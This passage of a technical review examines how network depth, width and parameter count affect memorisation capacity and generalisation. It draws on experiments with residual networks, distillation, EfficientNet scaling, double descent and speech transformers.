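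*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why this does not contradict classical theory, in which a class of functions is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theory must hold for every possible data distribution, while the puzzle in deep learning concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

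### Depth when width is unlimited

That exception matters for the work of Parkinson and colleagues, whose learners explicitly trade off training loss against the size of the weights. Their networks can have any width, so parameter count does not limit them. Parkinson and colleagues ask whether a depth-3 network then needs fewer examples than a depth-2 network to learn the same function.

For some functions the difference is exponential. One such function takes two random unit vectors with d coordinates each, multiplies their inner product by √d, and passes the result through a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. A depth-3 network can approximate the inner product with its first hidden layer, because a product of two coordinates can be written as a difference of two squares, and compute the sawtooth with its second. The number of examples it needs to reach a squared error of ε grows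 as d¹⁵/ε², which is polynomial in d.

Parkinson and colleagues let the depth-2 learner choose, from all the best trade-offs between training loss and weight size, the one with the lowest test error, which a real learner could not identify. Even with this advantage, its expected error stays above 0.0001 when the dimension d is high enough, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with d.

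The proof shows that a depth-2 network needs weights whose sum of squares is exponential in d to approximate the target. When d is large, though, it can fit n training points with a sum that grows only slightly faster than linearly in n. A learning rule that picks the smallest weights that fit the points never exceeds that sum, so until n is exponential in d, it returns a function that fits the points but does not approximate the target.

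If the depth-2 learner can learn a function from polynomially many examples, so can the depth-3 learner on the same input distribution, because adding a layer that passes its input on unchanged turns a depth-2 network into a depth-3 one with a moderate increase in weight size.

The exponent of 15 makes the positive result impractical as it stands, since d = 10 already gives 10¹⁵ examples before any constants, though Parkinson and colleagues regard their bounds as loose. The target also oscillates faster as d grows, like the functions in the older separations. The theorem compares only depths 2 and 3, and it assumes that the learner finds a solution with nearly the smallest possible weights. The target meets the condition that Malach and colleagues proved necessary for gradient descent, since a three-layer network can approximate it, but Parkinson and colleagues leave open how gradient descent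 would affect the result.

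## How much data can trained networks fit?

The four views differ on what determines the largest training set a network can fit: P alone, depth at a given P, the product of P and depth, or the labels and training recipe as much as the network's size. Theorems describe only the best possible weights, so testing these views requires training networks on larger and larger datasets and recording the size at which each one fails to fit the data.

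### Measuring effective model complexity

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) formally defines effective model complexity (EMC) for a training procedure and a source of data:

EMC = max {n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε}

where ε is a small tolerance. The same network therefore has one EMC for correctly labelled photographs and another for photographs with random labels.

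Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured EMC by trial and error:

1. Train the network from random weights on a small random sample.
2. If it classifies every example correctly, draw a new, larger sample and train again from new random weights.
3. If it fails, repeat the run with three more random seeds.
4. If those runs fail too, take the largest sample that the network fitted as its EMC.

Many networks can fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so ordinary datasets are too small to measure how much data these networks can fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make 20 million images in ten classes.

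A run can also fail simply because it stopped too early. To rule this out, they required each run to meet three conditions:

- The gradient of the loss over all examples had to be close to zero.
- The average loss had to stop falling for ten passes through the data in a row.
- The Hessian could have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the optimiser has stalled at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

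The gradient threshold was set by hand for each type of network. A run that passes all three checks has ended near a minimum, though a different training procedure might take the same network to a better minimum. Lowering the required training accuracy from 100% to 98% did not change the results much.

### Random labels

The number of random labels that networks could fit grew about linearly with their number of parameters, P, as the parameter-counting view predicts. But the networks fitted far fewer random labels than they had parameters, whereas linear regression can generally fit as many as it has parameters.

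In one experiment, convolutional networks with 8-bit weights fitted about one random label for every four parameters. A label from ten equally likely classes carries 3.3 bits, so these networks stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. That is at the low end of the 0.78 to 3.8 bits that experimenters have measured in transformer language models.

The number of bits in the labels does not fully explain how many examples a network can fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 at random to get versions with fewer classes, and found that networks fitted more examples when there were more classes. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the storage argument, because a random label carries 6.6 bits with 100 classes and 1 bit with two. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that with few classes, random labelling forces the network to give the same label to many pictures that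 look nothing alike.

Attri and Guth (2026) made the closest later measurement in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the width needed to fit each dataset size. For random labels, the required width grew roughly as n to the power 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the batch size and learning rate. P grows roughly as the square of the width in these networks, so the required P grew as n to the power 0.7 to 0.96. This is close to proportional and broadly agrees with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. It is a weaker test, though, because Attri and Guth ran each configuration once, stopped after 100 passes through the data and did not check whether training had reached a minimum. They also kept the depth fixed.

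The two studies disagree about how easily networks fit inputs that are pure noise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that replacing the images with noise raised EMC for both convolutional and fully connected networks, perhaps because random points lie far apart and are easy to separate. Attri and Guth found that random pixels were the hardest data to fit. Some of their runs on noise were unstable, so the limit on training time may explain the difference.

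### True labels and the training recipe

Networks fit many more examples when the labels are correct. In experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, convolutional networks could fit more images with correct labels than they had parameters, but fully connected networks could not.

Suppose a network classifies 90% of new pictures correctly. If we add 1,000 correctly labelled pictures to its training set, it has to learn the labels of only about 100 of them, because it already predicts the rest correctly. If the labels are instead chosen at random from ten classes, its predictions will be wrong for about 900.

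Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, prove a bound that follows similar logic. For a dataset with two classes, they cover the images of each class with balls that stop short of the other class. The size of the network they construct depends on the number of balls and the geometry of the classes, not directly on the number of images. Adding an image inside an existing ball may not require a larger network. With random labels, near neighbours often belong to opposite classes, so the number of balls has to grow with the dataset. The theorem covers only networks of threshold units whose output does not change when the image shifts horizontally or vertically. Such a network cannot fit a dataset that gives different labels to shifted copies of the same image.

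Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues predicted generalisation from the percentage by which a network's EMC on true labels exceeded its EMC on random labels. The larger this gain, the smaller the generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 among convolutional networks and −0.87 among fully connected ones. Part of this relationship is automatic, since a network that generalises well already predicts most extra true labels correctly and needs little further training to fit them. The gain is a good indicator of generalisation within one family of networks, but the correlation does not show that it causes good generalisation.

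The training procedure also affects how much data a network can fit. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, fitted more correctly labelled data than gradient descent on the full dataset, although many researchers believe that its randomness limits overfitting. It fitted about as much as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser. With random labels, its advantage over full-dataset gradient descent disappeared. A penalty on large weights lowered EMC. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat regions of the loss, improved generalisation but did not lower EMC, even on random labels.

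These results support one criticism of size measures, that the same network can have very different capacities for different data. They also support parameter counting as a rule when the architecture, training recipe and kind of data are fixed.

### Depth against width

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also enlarged networks in different ways and compared them at the same P. In their main comparison, which used convolutional networks with residual connections, adding layers raised EMC more per added parameter than adding filters. This was also true with random labels, so better generalisation cannot explain the difference.

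Rules that increase depth and width together also did well. The best was ResNet-RS, in which the way a network is enlarged depends on its size, the length of training and the amount of data, although it was not designed to maximise how much a network can fit. For vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image, enlarging one dimension at a time could be worse than enlarging them together.

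Experiments on fully connected networks do not show the same advantage for depth. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) trained networks of about 8,000 parameters, with two, three or five hidden layers, on varying numbers of random points on a sphere with random yes-or-no labels. At every depth, the networks could no longer fit the data once there were between 2.8 and 2.9 points per parameter. If capacity grew as P × L, the networks with five hidden layers should have fitted about twice as many points as those with two.

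Geiger and colleagues explain this with an analogy to grains that jam when packed too tightly. Suppose training is stuck and m of the n examples remain unfitted. Their loss function is zero for examples that the network fits with some margin to spare, so only the m unfitted examples still hold the weights in place, and each can do so in at most one direction. In the other directions, the loss can fall if the network's output curves the right way, and for ReLU networks this is so in about half of all P directions. Kinks in the ReLU function block between 21% and 25% of the directions. The unfitted examples have to block the rest, so

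m ≥ P/2 − P/4 = P/4

Since m cannot exceed n, training can get stuck only if P is at most 4n. None of the constants in this argument depends on depth. However, the argument is not a rigorous proof, and its limit is loose, since the networks in the experiment needed only about 0.35n parameters.

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2018), Spigler, Geiger and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, classifying digits as odd or even. The number of parameters needed to fit the data was much smaller than for random data and grew more slowly than n.

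Several differences between the experiments probably help explain why some networks fit 2.8 points per parameter while others fit far fewer random labels than they have parameters. A yes-or-no label carries 1 bit and a ten-class label 3.3, random points on a sphere are easier to separate than photographs, and the small networks had few inputs. Geiger and colleagues also trained for up to ten million steps. When they cut training short, networks of every size they tried failed to fit large datasets.

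Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, carried out a fixed-budget comparison on CIFAR-10. They did not look for the largest dataset that each network could fit, but measured how complicated a function it had learned. Szymanski and colleagues collect the linear functions that a ReLU network computes around N training images and record, for every pair, the fraction of the images to which both give the same label. This produces an N × N similarity matrix. Its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, give the conceptual capacity in bits:

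K = −Σ λ log₂ λ

If all the linear functions agree everywhere, K is 0. If they form four equally large groups that never agree with one another, K is 2, which corresponds to 2² = 4 distinct concepts.

Szymanski and colleagues kept P at about 4.6 million and made fully connected networks deeper and narrower. Before training, the deeper networks had a higher K on average. After training, K was about the same for all networks with at least three layers, while the training error fell slightly with depth. Networks with fewer than three layers had a low K and did not fit the training images perfectly, which Szymanski and colleagues attribute to insufficient complexity.

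This explanation is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues fitted all the CIFAR-10 labels with a network that had one hidden layer and far fewer parameters. Szymanski and colleagues trained their networks differently, and they kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error, which need not be the epoch with the best fit. Their shallow networks probably had enough capacity to fit the labels, even though the trained weights did not.

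The evidence that depth helps networks fit more data comes mainly from residual networks. For plain fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers, the total number of parameters seems to determine how much they can fit. Morris and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for depth when they compared transformers.

### When extra layers make fitting harder

In some networks, extra depth makes training fit the data less well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain convolutional networks (simple stacks of layers) with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had higher training and test error. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because it would lower the training error. Based on either parameter count or depth, the larger network should have fit the data better.

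Limited representational capacity can't explain why the 56-layer network has higher training error than the 20-layer one. If the deeper network used the 20-layer network's weights and each extra layer were the identity, passing its input on unchanged, it would compute the same function and have the same training error. A ReLU layer can be the identity here because its inputs are already non-negative, and a ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The 56-layer network therefore has a solution at least as good as the 20-layer network's, but the optimiser fails to find it, or can't find it in a reasonable time.

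He and colleagues changed the network to make this solution easy to reach. They added a residual connection, also called a skip connection, around every pair of layers, so that the pair computes

output = F(x) + x

where x is the input and F is the function computed by the two layers. With weights of zero, F(x) is zero and the input passes through unchanged. The layers have to learn only a correction to their input. Skip connections of this kind add no parameters, so He and colleagues could compare networks with the same P, L and W. These were the error rates on the ImageNet validation images:

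| Layers | Plain | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than the plain 18-layer one throughout training. Adding skip connections lowered the 34-layer network's validation error by 3.5 percentage points, which made it more accurate than the 18-layer network. Skip connections made almost no difference to the error at 18 layers.

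Earlier deep networks often failed because the signal or the gradient shrank to almost zero as it passed through the layers. Kaiming He and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the problem in their very deep plain networks, because they normalised the signals at every layer and found gradients of a healthy size. They conjecture that these networks converge extremely slowly, but they left the cause open.

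The result fits Roberts and Yaida's prediction that each kind of network has a best depth and that residual connections increase that depth. It also limits the scope of the finding that extra layers raise EMC more than extra filters do, because that comparison used networks with skip connections. Adding layers to a network without skip connections could well lower its EMC, although its representational capacity can only grow.

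### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

The optimiser can fail on shallow networks too. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Lei Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana asked whether a network with one hidden layer does worse than a deep one because it cannot compute the right function or because training fails to find that function. The shallow network (the student) learned to copy the outputs of an accurate deep model (the teacher) instead of the original labels.

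The student was trained to match the scores that the teacher computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 30 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student trained on these probabilities would concentrate on the third class and almost ignore the other two, whereas one trained on the scores also learns how the unlikely classes compare.

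The main test used TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings in which a network has to identify the sounds. The teacher was a group of nine convolutional networks with about 125 million parameters in total and an error rate of 18.5%.

| Network | Learned from | P | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| 3 hidden layers, 2,000 units each | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
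| 1 hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Convolutional, with 3 further hidden layers | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| 1 hidden layer, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| 1 hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher | 180 million | 20.0% |

When the networks were trained on labels, the deeper one was more accurate at 12 million parameters, and giving the shallow network 15 times as many parameters did not help it. When trained to imitate a teacher network, a shallow network of the same size matched the deeper fully connected one. Its one hidden layer could therefore represent an equally accurate function, but training on labels did not find it. The student networks also had a layer of 250 linear units before the hidden layer. This layer speeds up training but does not expand what the network can represent, because its incoming and outgoing weights can be multiplied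 into a single matrix.

The comparison somewhat favours the shallow student, which learned from nine good convolutional networks, while the three-layer network learned only from the labels. Ba and Caruana do not show how well a deep student would have done with the same teacher. The shallow student also needed about 14 times as many parameters as the convolutional network, and its error was still slightly higher.

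Images were harder, and networks without convolution did badly on CIFAR-10 at any depth. One with two hidden layers and about 10 million parameters had an error of 57.8%. Ba and Caruana therefore gave their students one convolutional layer, followed by a very wide hidden layer, and added a million images labelled by the teacher. These students were about as accurate as networks with several convolutional layers, but they had more parameters because a wide, fully connected layer doesn't reuse its weights across the image as convolutional layers do.

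In 2016 Gregor Urban, Caruana and others returned to the question in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* and answered yes for CIFAR-10. With a similar number of parameters, student networks could not approach the accuracy of a deep convolutional teacher unless they also had several convolutional layers, though they needed fewer than the teacher.

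## Does depth or width improve generalisation in image and speech networks?

Extra depth and extra width can both help a network fit its training data, but their effects on new data differ more. Most of the early evidence comes from image recognition, where depth also enlarges the patch of the image that each unit responds to, an effect that has little to do with capacity. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer responds to a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and each further layer makes the patch two pixels wider and taller. Halving the resolution between layers makes it grow faster. Some of the benefit of depth in these networks may therefore come from letting units combine distant parts of a picture, which a fully connected layer can do in one step.

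### Street numbers

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2013) varied depth and parameter count separately. Its networks had to transcribe whole house numbers from photographs, and any transcription with a wrong digit counted as an error. Earlier systems located the number, split it into digits and then recognised each digit. Goodfellow et al. trained a single network to do all three steps, with one output for the length of the number and one for each of up to five digits.

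On a public set of about 200,000 street numbers, accuracy rose with depth. The best network had eleven hidden layers, the most tested, and transcribed 96.03% of the numbers correctly. In a control experiment, shallower networks were given more parameters by enlarging their layers, but they did not match the deeper ones, mainly because they overfitted. According to *Deep Learning*, the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, the shallow networks began to overfit at around 20 million parameters, while the deep ones still benefited from having more than 60 million.

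This is good evidence that parameter count is not the only thing that matters. But the point at which a network overfits also depends on the amount of data. On Google's second, private set of tens of millions of street numbers, Goodfellow and colleagues saw no significant overfitting and stopped using dropout. They did not repeat the shallow control on that set, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have remained. The task may also favour depth unusually strongly. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the early layers find the number and separate its digits so that the later layers can recognise them.

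### A thousand layers or a wider network

Once skip connections had solved the training problem that made a plain 56-layer network worse than a 20-layer one, He and colleagues could push depth much further. On CIFAR-10 they kept the widths fixed and added layers:

| Layers | P | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

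The figure for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, so this time the problem was not optimisation. He and colleagues attributed it to overfitting, suggesting that 19.4 million parameters may be too many for such a small dataset.

If that were the whole explanation, a wide network with as many parameters should do badly too. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, multiplied the number of filters in each residual block by a factor k and cut the number of layers. The results below are medians of five runs, except for the thin 1,001-layer network, whose figures come from earlier work:

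| Layers | k | P | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 | 8 | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The 28-layer network has almost twice as many parameters as the 1,202-layer one but about half its error on CIFAR-10, so a large parameter count does not by itself cause overfitting here. The 40-layer network also trained eight times faster than the 1,001-layer one, because graphics processors handle a few large layers more efficiently than many small ones.

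Differences in training complicate the comparison. With a smaller batch size, the error of the 1,001-layer network fell to 4.64%, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis used a stronger penalty on large weights than He and colleagues did. Training matters even more for the 1,202-layer network. Zagoruyko and Komodakis list results for stochastic depth, a method that switches off random residual blocks during training. It cut that network's error from 7.93% to 4.91%, below the 5.23% of a 110-layer network that used the same method. So the harm from extreme depth came at least partly from how the network was trained.

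Zagoruyko and Komodakis suspect that skip connections are part of the problem. The gradient can flow around a block as easily as through it, so nothing forces every block to learn something useful. In line with this, He and colleagues found that each layer changes the signal less in deeper residual networks. Greater width can also produce redundancy. Google's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021) describes long runs of consecutive layers with highly similar representations, which appear when residual networks become deeper or wider.

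Depth still helped up to a point. A separate sweep by Zagoruyko and Komodakis on CIFAR-10 included two pairs of networks with nearly equal parameter counts. At about 17 million parameters, the 22-layer network had a lower error than the 16-layer one (4.38% against 4.56%). At about 36 million, the 28-layer network had a lower error than the 40-layer one (4.17% against 4.66%).

On ImageNet, which is larger and harder, they widened an 18-layer and a 34-layer network and found similar accuracy at similar parameter counts. Their numbers favour the deeper network slightly:

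| 18 layers: P | Error | 34 layers: P | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.9 million | 27.06% | 21.8 million | 26.77% |
| 45.6 million | 25.58% | 48.6 million | 24.50% |
| 101.8 million | 24.06% | 86.0 million | 23.39% |

The 34-layer network had the lower error in all three pairs, and in two of them it also had fewer parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis conclude that residual networks get their power mainly from the residual blocks and not from extreme depth. That seems right for networks with hundreds of layers, but it doesn't follow that depth is unimportant in an 18-layer network.

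### Scaling everything at once

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, dropped the choice between depth and width. They scaled a small convolutional network in three ways: more layers, more filters per layer, and higher-resolution images. If d, w and r are the factors by which depth, width and resolution grow, the arithmetic needed to process one image grows as

d × w² × r²

while the parameter count grows only as d × w², because the same filters slide over a larger image. Tan and Le looked for the combination that gave the best accuracy when compute doubled. It was d = 1.2, w = 1.1 and r = 1.15. They then repeated the same step to build larger and larger networks.

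The starting network needed 0.39 billion operations per image and classified about 77% of ImageNet images correctly. At about 1.8 billion operations, they compared the different ways of spending the extra compute. The last column estimates the growth in P from the formula:

| What grows | Accuracy | Growth in P |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 79.0% | about 4.6 times |
| Width only | 78.9% | about 4.6 times |
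| Resolution only | 79.1% | none |
| All three | 81.1% | about 2.4 times |

Scaling depth alone and scaling width alone improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount. Scaling depth, width and input resolution together improved it by about twice as much, with roughly half the parameters. Neither depth nor parameter count would have predicted this ranking. Parameter count is an even worse predictor across different designs, since an EfficientNet with 7.8 million parameters reached 79.1% and a 152-layer residual network with 60 million reached 77.8%.

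Tan and Le held compute constant but let P vary, so their comparison is not fixed-budget in the sense used for language models. They also found the best ratio by searching around one small network. They note that searching around a larger network might find a better ratio but would take too much compute.

### Double descent

The wide networks did well despite having far more parameters than training images, which is unexpected under textbook statistics. In the classical account, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model grows and then rising as it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again as the model grows further. They called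 this double descent.

Linear regression shows why there is a peak. Suppose there are n examples with d independent, normally distributed inputs, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². When many solutions fit the data, take the one with the smallest weights. The noise then adds an expected error on new inputs of

- σ² × d / (n − d − 1) when d is less than n − 1
- σ² × n / (d − n − 1) when d is greater than n + 1

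For n = 100 this gives:

| Coefficients d | Extra error, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 coefficients, there is essentially one solution that fits all the noisy labels, and it usually has very large weights. With 1,000 there are infinitely many, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the coefficients. The formula covers only the error due to noise. With more coefficients than examples, the solution with the smallest weights also misses part of the true signal, so a bigger model does better overall only if the extra inputs are useful or noise causes enough of the error.

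In neural networks the peak should come where the effective model complexity is about equal to the number of training examples. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports such peaks in deep networks, both as networks grow and as training continues. It also reports that, as a result, more training data can make a network worse. The same can happen in the regression formula. With 110 coefficients, the noise adds 0.85σ² for 50 examples but 11.1σ² for 100, because the extra data move the model from well past the threshold to close to it.

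Double descent explains how extra parameters can help a network generalise even after it fits all its training data. But most experiments have enlarged networks by widening them, so adding layers may not have the same effect.

### When depth raises test error

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found that depth and width affect generalisation differently. They trained residual networks of three widths and up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 500 passes through the data. All the networks reached a training loss near zero. Widening the networks lowered test error, as double descent predicts. When they kept the width fixed and added layers, test loss fell to a minimum and then rose.

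The same U-shape appeared as depth increased in convolutional networks of infinite width, whose predictions can be calculated exactly without random initial weights. This result, on 500 pictures of planes and trucks, rules out a quirk of initialisation or normalisation as the cause.

The explanation uses convolutional networks without non-linear functions. Training an infinitely wide network of this kind amounts to comparing images using a table with one weight for each pair of pixels. If the network averages over positions at the end, the table at depth zero gives every pair the same weight, so the network compares only the total brightness of two images. With zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros, each layer shifts weight away from pairs of distant pixels.

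As depth approaches infinity, only the weights on single pixels remain, and the network ignores all relations between neighbouring pixels. For a strip of four pixels, the formula implies that each layer eventually multiplies the weight on adjacent pairs by about 0.92 relative to single pixels, and the weight on pairs two apart by about 0.76. Ten layers at these rates multiply the relative weights by 0.44 and 0.07. The weights suit real images best at an intermediate depth.

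An earlier version of the work, *Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?* (2020), illustrates the loss with a toy problem. The training set has two images, one with a blue pixel in the top left corner and one with a red pixel there. The test images have the coloured pixel somewhere in the lower right. A linear convolutional network with five layers classified every test image correctly, because its filters treat all positions alike. Networks with 20 or more layers still fitted both training images but did no better than chance on the test images. In experiments with ordinary convolutional networks, accuracy fell towards that of a fully connected network as depth grew.

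The result has several limits:

- The width stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show that a deeper network does worse at equal P.
- It applies to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Nichani and colleagues say that this is why it does not contradict the gains from depth in EfficientNet, whose networks do not reach a training loss near zero.
- The theory depends on the padding. With circular padding, where the filters wrap around to the opposite edge, the table of weights does not change with depth at all.

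The best depth probably also rises with the difficulty of the task. In the earlier experiments, the depth at which accuracy began to fall seemed to increase as the number of classes rose from two to ten. *An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity* (Konuk and Smith, 2019) trained residual networks of several depths and widths on up to 3,761 classes of images. Larger networks were more accurate at every number of classes, and the absolute gain from size was larger with more classes. The networks were trained for only 90 passes through the data, and not all the planned repetitions were completed.

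The earlier version goes too far in advising practitioners to reduce depth whenever a network nears 100% training accuracy, and in suggesting that width is the driving force behind deep learning. The stochastic depth results show that changing the training recipe can make 1,000 extra layers helpful instead of harmful.

### Optimiser or architecture

Widening and deepening a network might affect generalisation in two ways. They change which functions are common among all the weight settings that fit the data, and they change which of those settings training finds. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the two by replacing the optimiser with blind guessing:

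1. Draw all the weights of a network at random.
2. Keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat until there are enough networks, and measure their average accuracy on new examples.

Peleg and Hein compared networks that fit the data without any optimiser with networks of the same shape that stochastic gradient descent had trained to zero training error. Any generalisation in the first group comes from the architecture. An effect of width or depth that appears equally in both groups is therefore due to the architecture, while one that appears only in the trained networks is due to the optimiser.

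A randomly guessed yes-or-no function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and each extra example doubles that number. Because guessing takes so many tries, Peleg and Hein used two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with very few training images. They mainly used a small convolutional network, and confirmed the main results with a fully connected network and a small residual network.

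| Change | Networks trained by gradient descent | Randomly sampled networks | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | better on new data | almost no change | optimiser |
| More depth | worse on new data | worse, to a similar degree | architecture |

In wider networks, gradient descent found solutions with a larger margin between the training examples and the class boundary. Adding layers made solutions that generalise poorly more common among those that fit the training data, and gradient descent did not offset this.

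Chiang and others argued in 2023, using the same guessing method, that the optimiser adds little to generalisation. Peleg and Hein traced that result to the starting weights. Chiang and others drew them uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs so large that the gradients almost vanish once it fits the data, so training stops with the decision boundary still very close to some of the examples. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initial scale, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to guessing, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change which class the network chooses.

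Peleg and Hein argue that when depth does improve generalisation, the improvement comes from the architecture. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because depth hurt generalisation in the cases they tested. Results from 16 training images may also not hold for 50,000, because extra layers help least on simple tasks with little data.

A recent theorem describes why guessing works at all. Madhow and Wang consider networks of width W and depth L whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit n noiseless examples. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth l, can already compute the true function closely. One can embed this small network in the large one in a vast number of ways, so it accounts for a large share of all the settings that fit. The probability that a random one is noticeably wrong on a new input is then at most of order

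w l W L / n

up to logarithmic factors. The VC bound would give W²L²/n. For a small network with w = 10 and l = 3 inside one with W = 1,000 and L = 10, a million examples give 0.3 by the new bound and 100 by the VC bound, ignoring constants.

At a fixed parameter count, WL grows as the square root of L, so the bound gets weaker as the network gets deeper and narrower. This fits the harm from depth that Peleg and Hein observed. The bound also grows with width, but their randomly sampled networks hardly changed as they became wider, so it is too pessimistic about width at least. It is weaker still when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. Madhow and Wang can then only bound the error to the order of that fraction multiplied by W, which is uninformative for a wide network with even a few bad labels in a thousand.

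### Speech at a fixed budget

Most of these image experiments changed P along with depth. A 2026 study of Finnish speech recognition avoids this and uses far more data. Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, trained transformers on 471,000 hours of unlabelled speech and then on 4,600 hours with transcripts. They kept P at about 95 million, except that the shallowest model had 90.6 million. The scores are word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken:

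| Test set | 6 layers | 12 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial speech | 28.30 | 22.28 | 21.33 | 21.66 |
| Parliament, first set | 14.08 | 10.72 | 10.64 | 10.69 |
| Parliament, second set | 11.58 | 8.70 | 8.66 | 8.73 |
| Common Voice | 15.60 | 9.74 | 8.99 | 8.77 |
| FLEURS | 17.13 | 13.02 | 12.71 | 12.85 |
| Radio broadcasts | 31.49 | 24.85 | 23.91 | 24.57 |

Going from 6 to 12 layers cut errors by a fifth to two fifths. Going from 12 to 18 helped a little on all six test sets, but going from 18 to 24 helped on only one. Getman and colleagues suggest that beyond 18 layers the loss of width cancels out the gain from depth.

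They cut parameters from different parts of the 18- and 24-layer models. The 18-layer model has the same width as the 12-layer one, 768, but half its feed-forward size, which is exactly the reduction that Petty and colleagues' formula requires. The 24-layer model has a width of only 576 and a larger feed-forward part. The peak at 18 layers may therefore depend on how they cut the parameters as well as on the number of layers. Some of the differences between 18 and 24 layers are also tiny, such as 0.05 points on the first parliamentary set.

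The type of layer mattered more than this last choice of depth. Conformers, which add a convolution to each transformer block, reached a word error rate of 5.69% on Common Voice with 17 layers and 96.5 million parameters, compared with 8.99% for the 18-layer transformer. Increasing their depth from 12 to 17 layers also improved results on all six test sets. Depth helped less consistently at 317 million parameters, where a 36-layer Conformer beat a 24-layer one on four test sets but had a higher word error rate on radio broadcasts (21.02% compared with 19.86%).

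## How should a language model divide its parameters between depth and width?

The Finnish speech transformers did best at about 18 layers, but all of them had about 95 million parameters. Language models range from millions of parameters to hundreds of billions, so their designers also need to know how the best depth changes as P grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that the split between depth and width hardly mattered within reasonable limits. Later experiments mostly confirm that loss changes slowly near the best shape, but their estimates of that shape differ. When P grows a hundredfold, the best depth doubles under one published law and grows eightfold under another.

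### A depth limit that rises with width

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, noticed that the data from Kaplan and colleagues favoured depth up to six layers, and looked for a reason the advantage might run out. They analysed a simplified transformer without normalisation, the feed-forward non-linearity or softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1). They measured capacity by separation rank, which describes how richly a function can relate one half of its input to the other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ form the first half and x₃ and x₄ the second. The function x₁x₃ has rank 1 because it is a single product of something from each half, while x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has rank 2 because it needs two such products.

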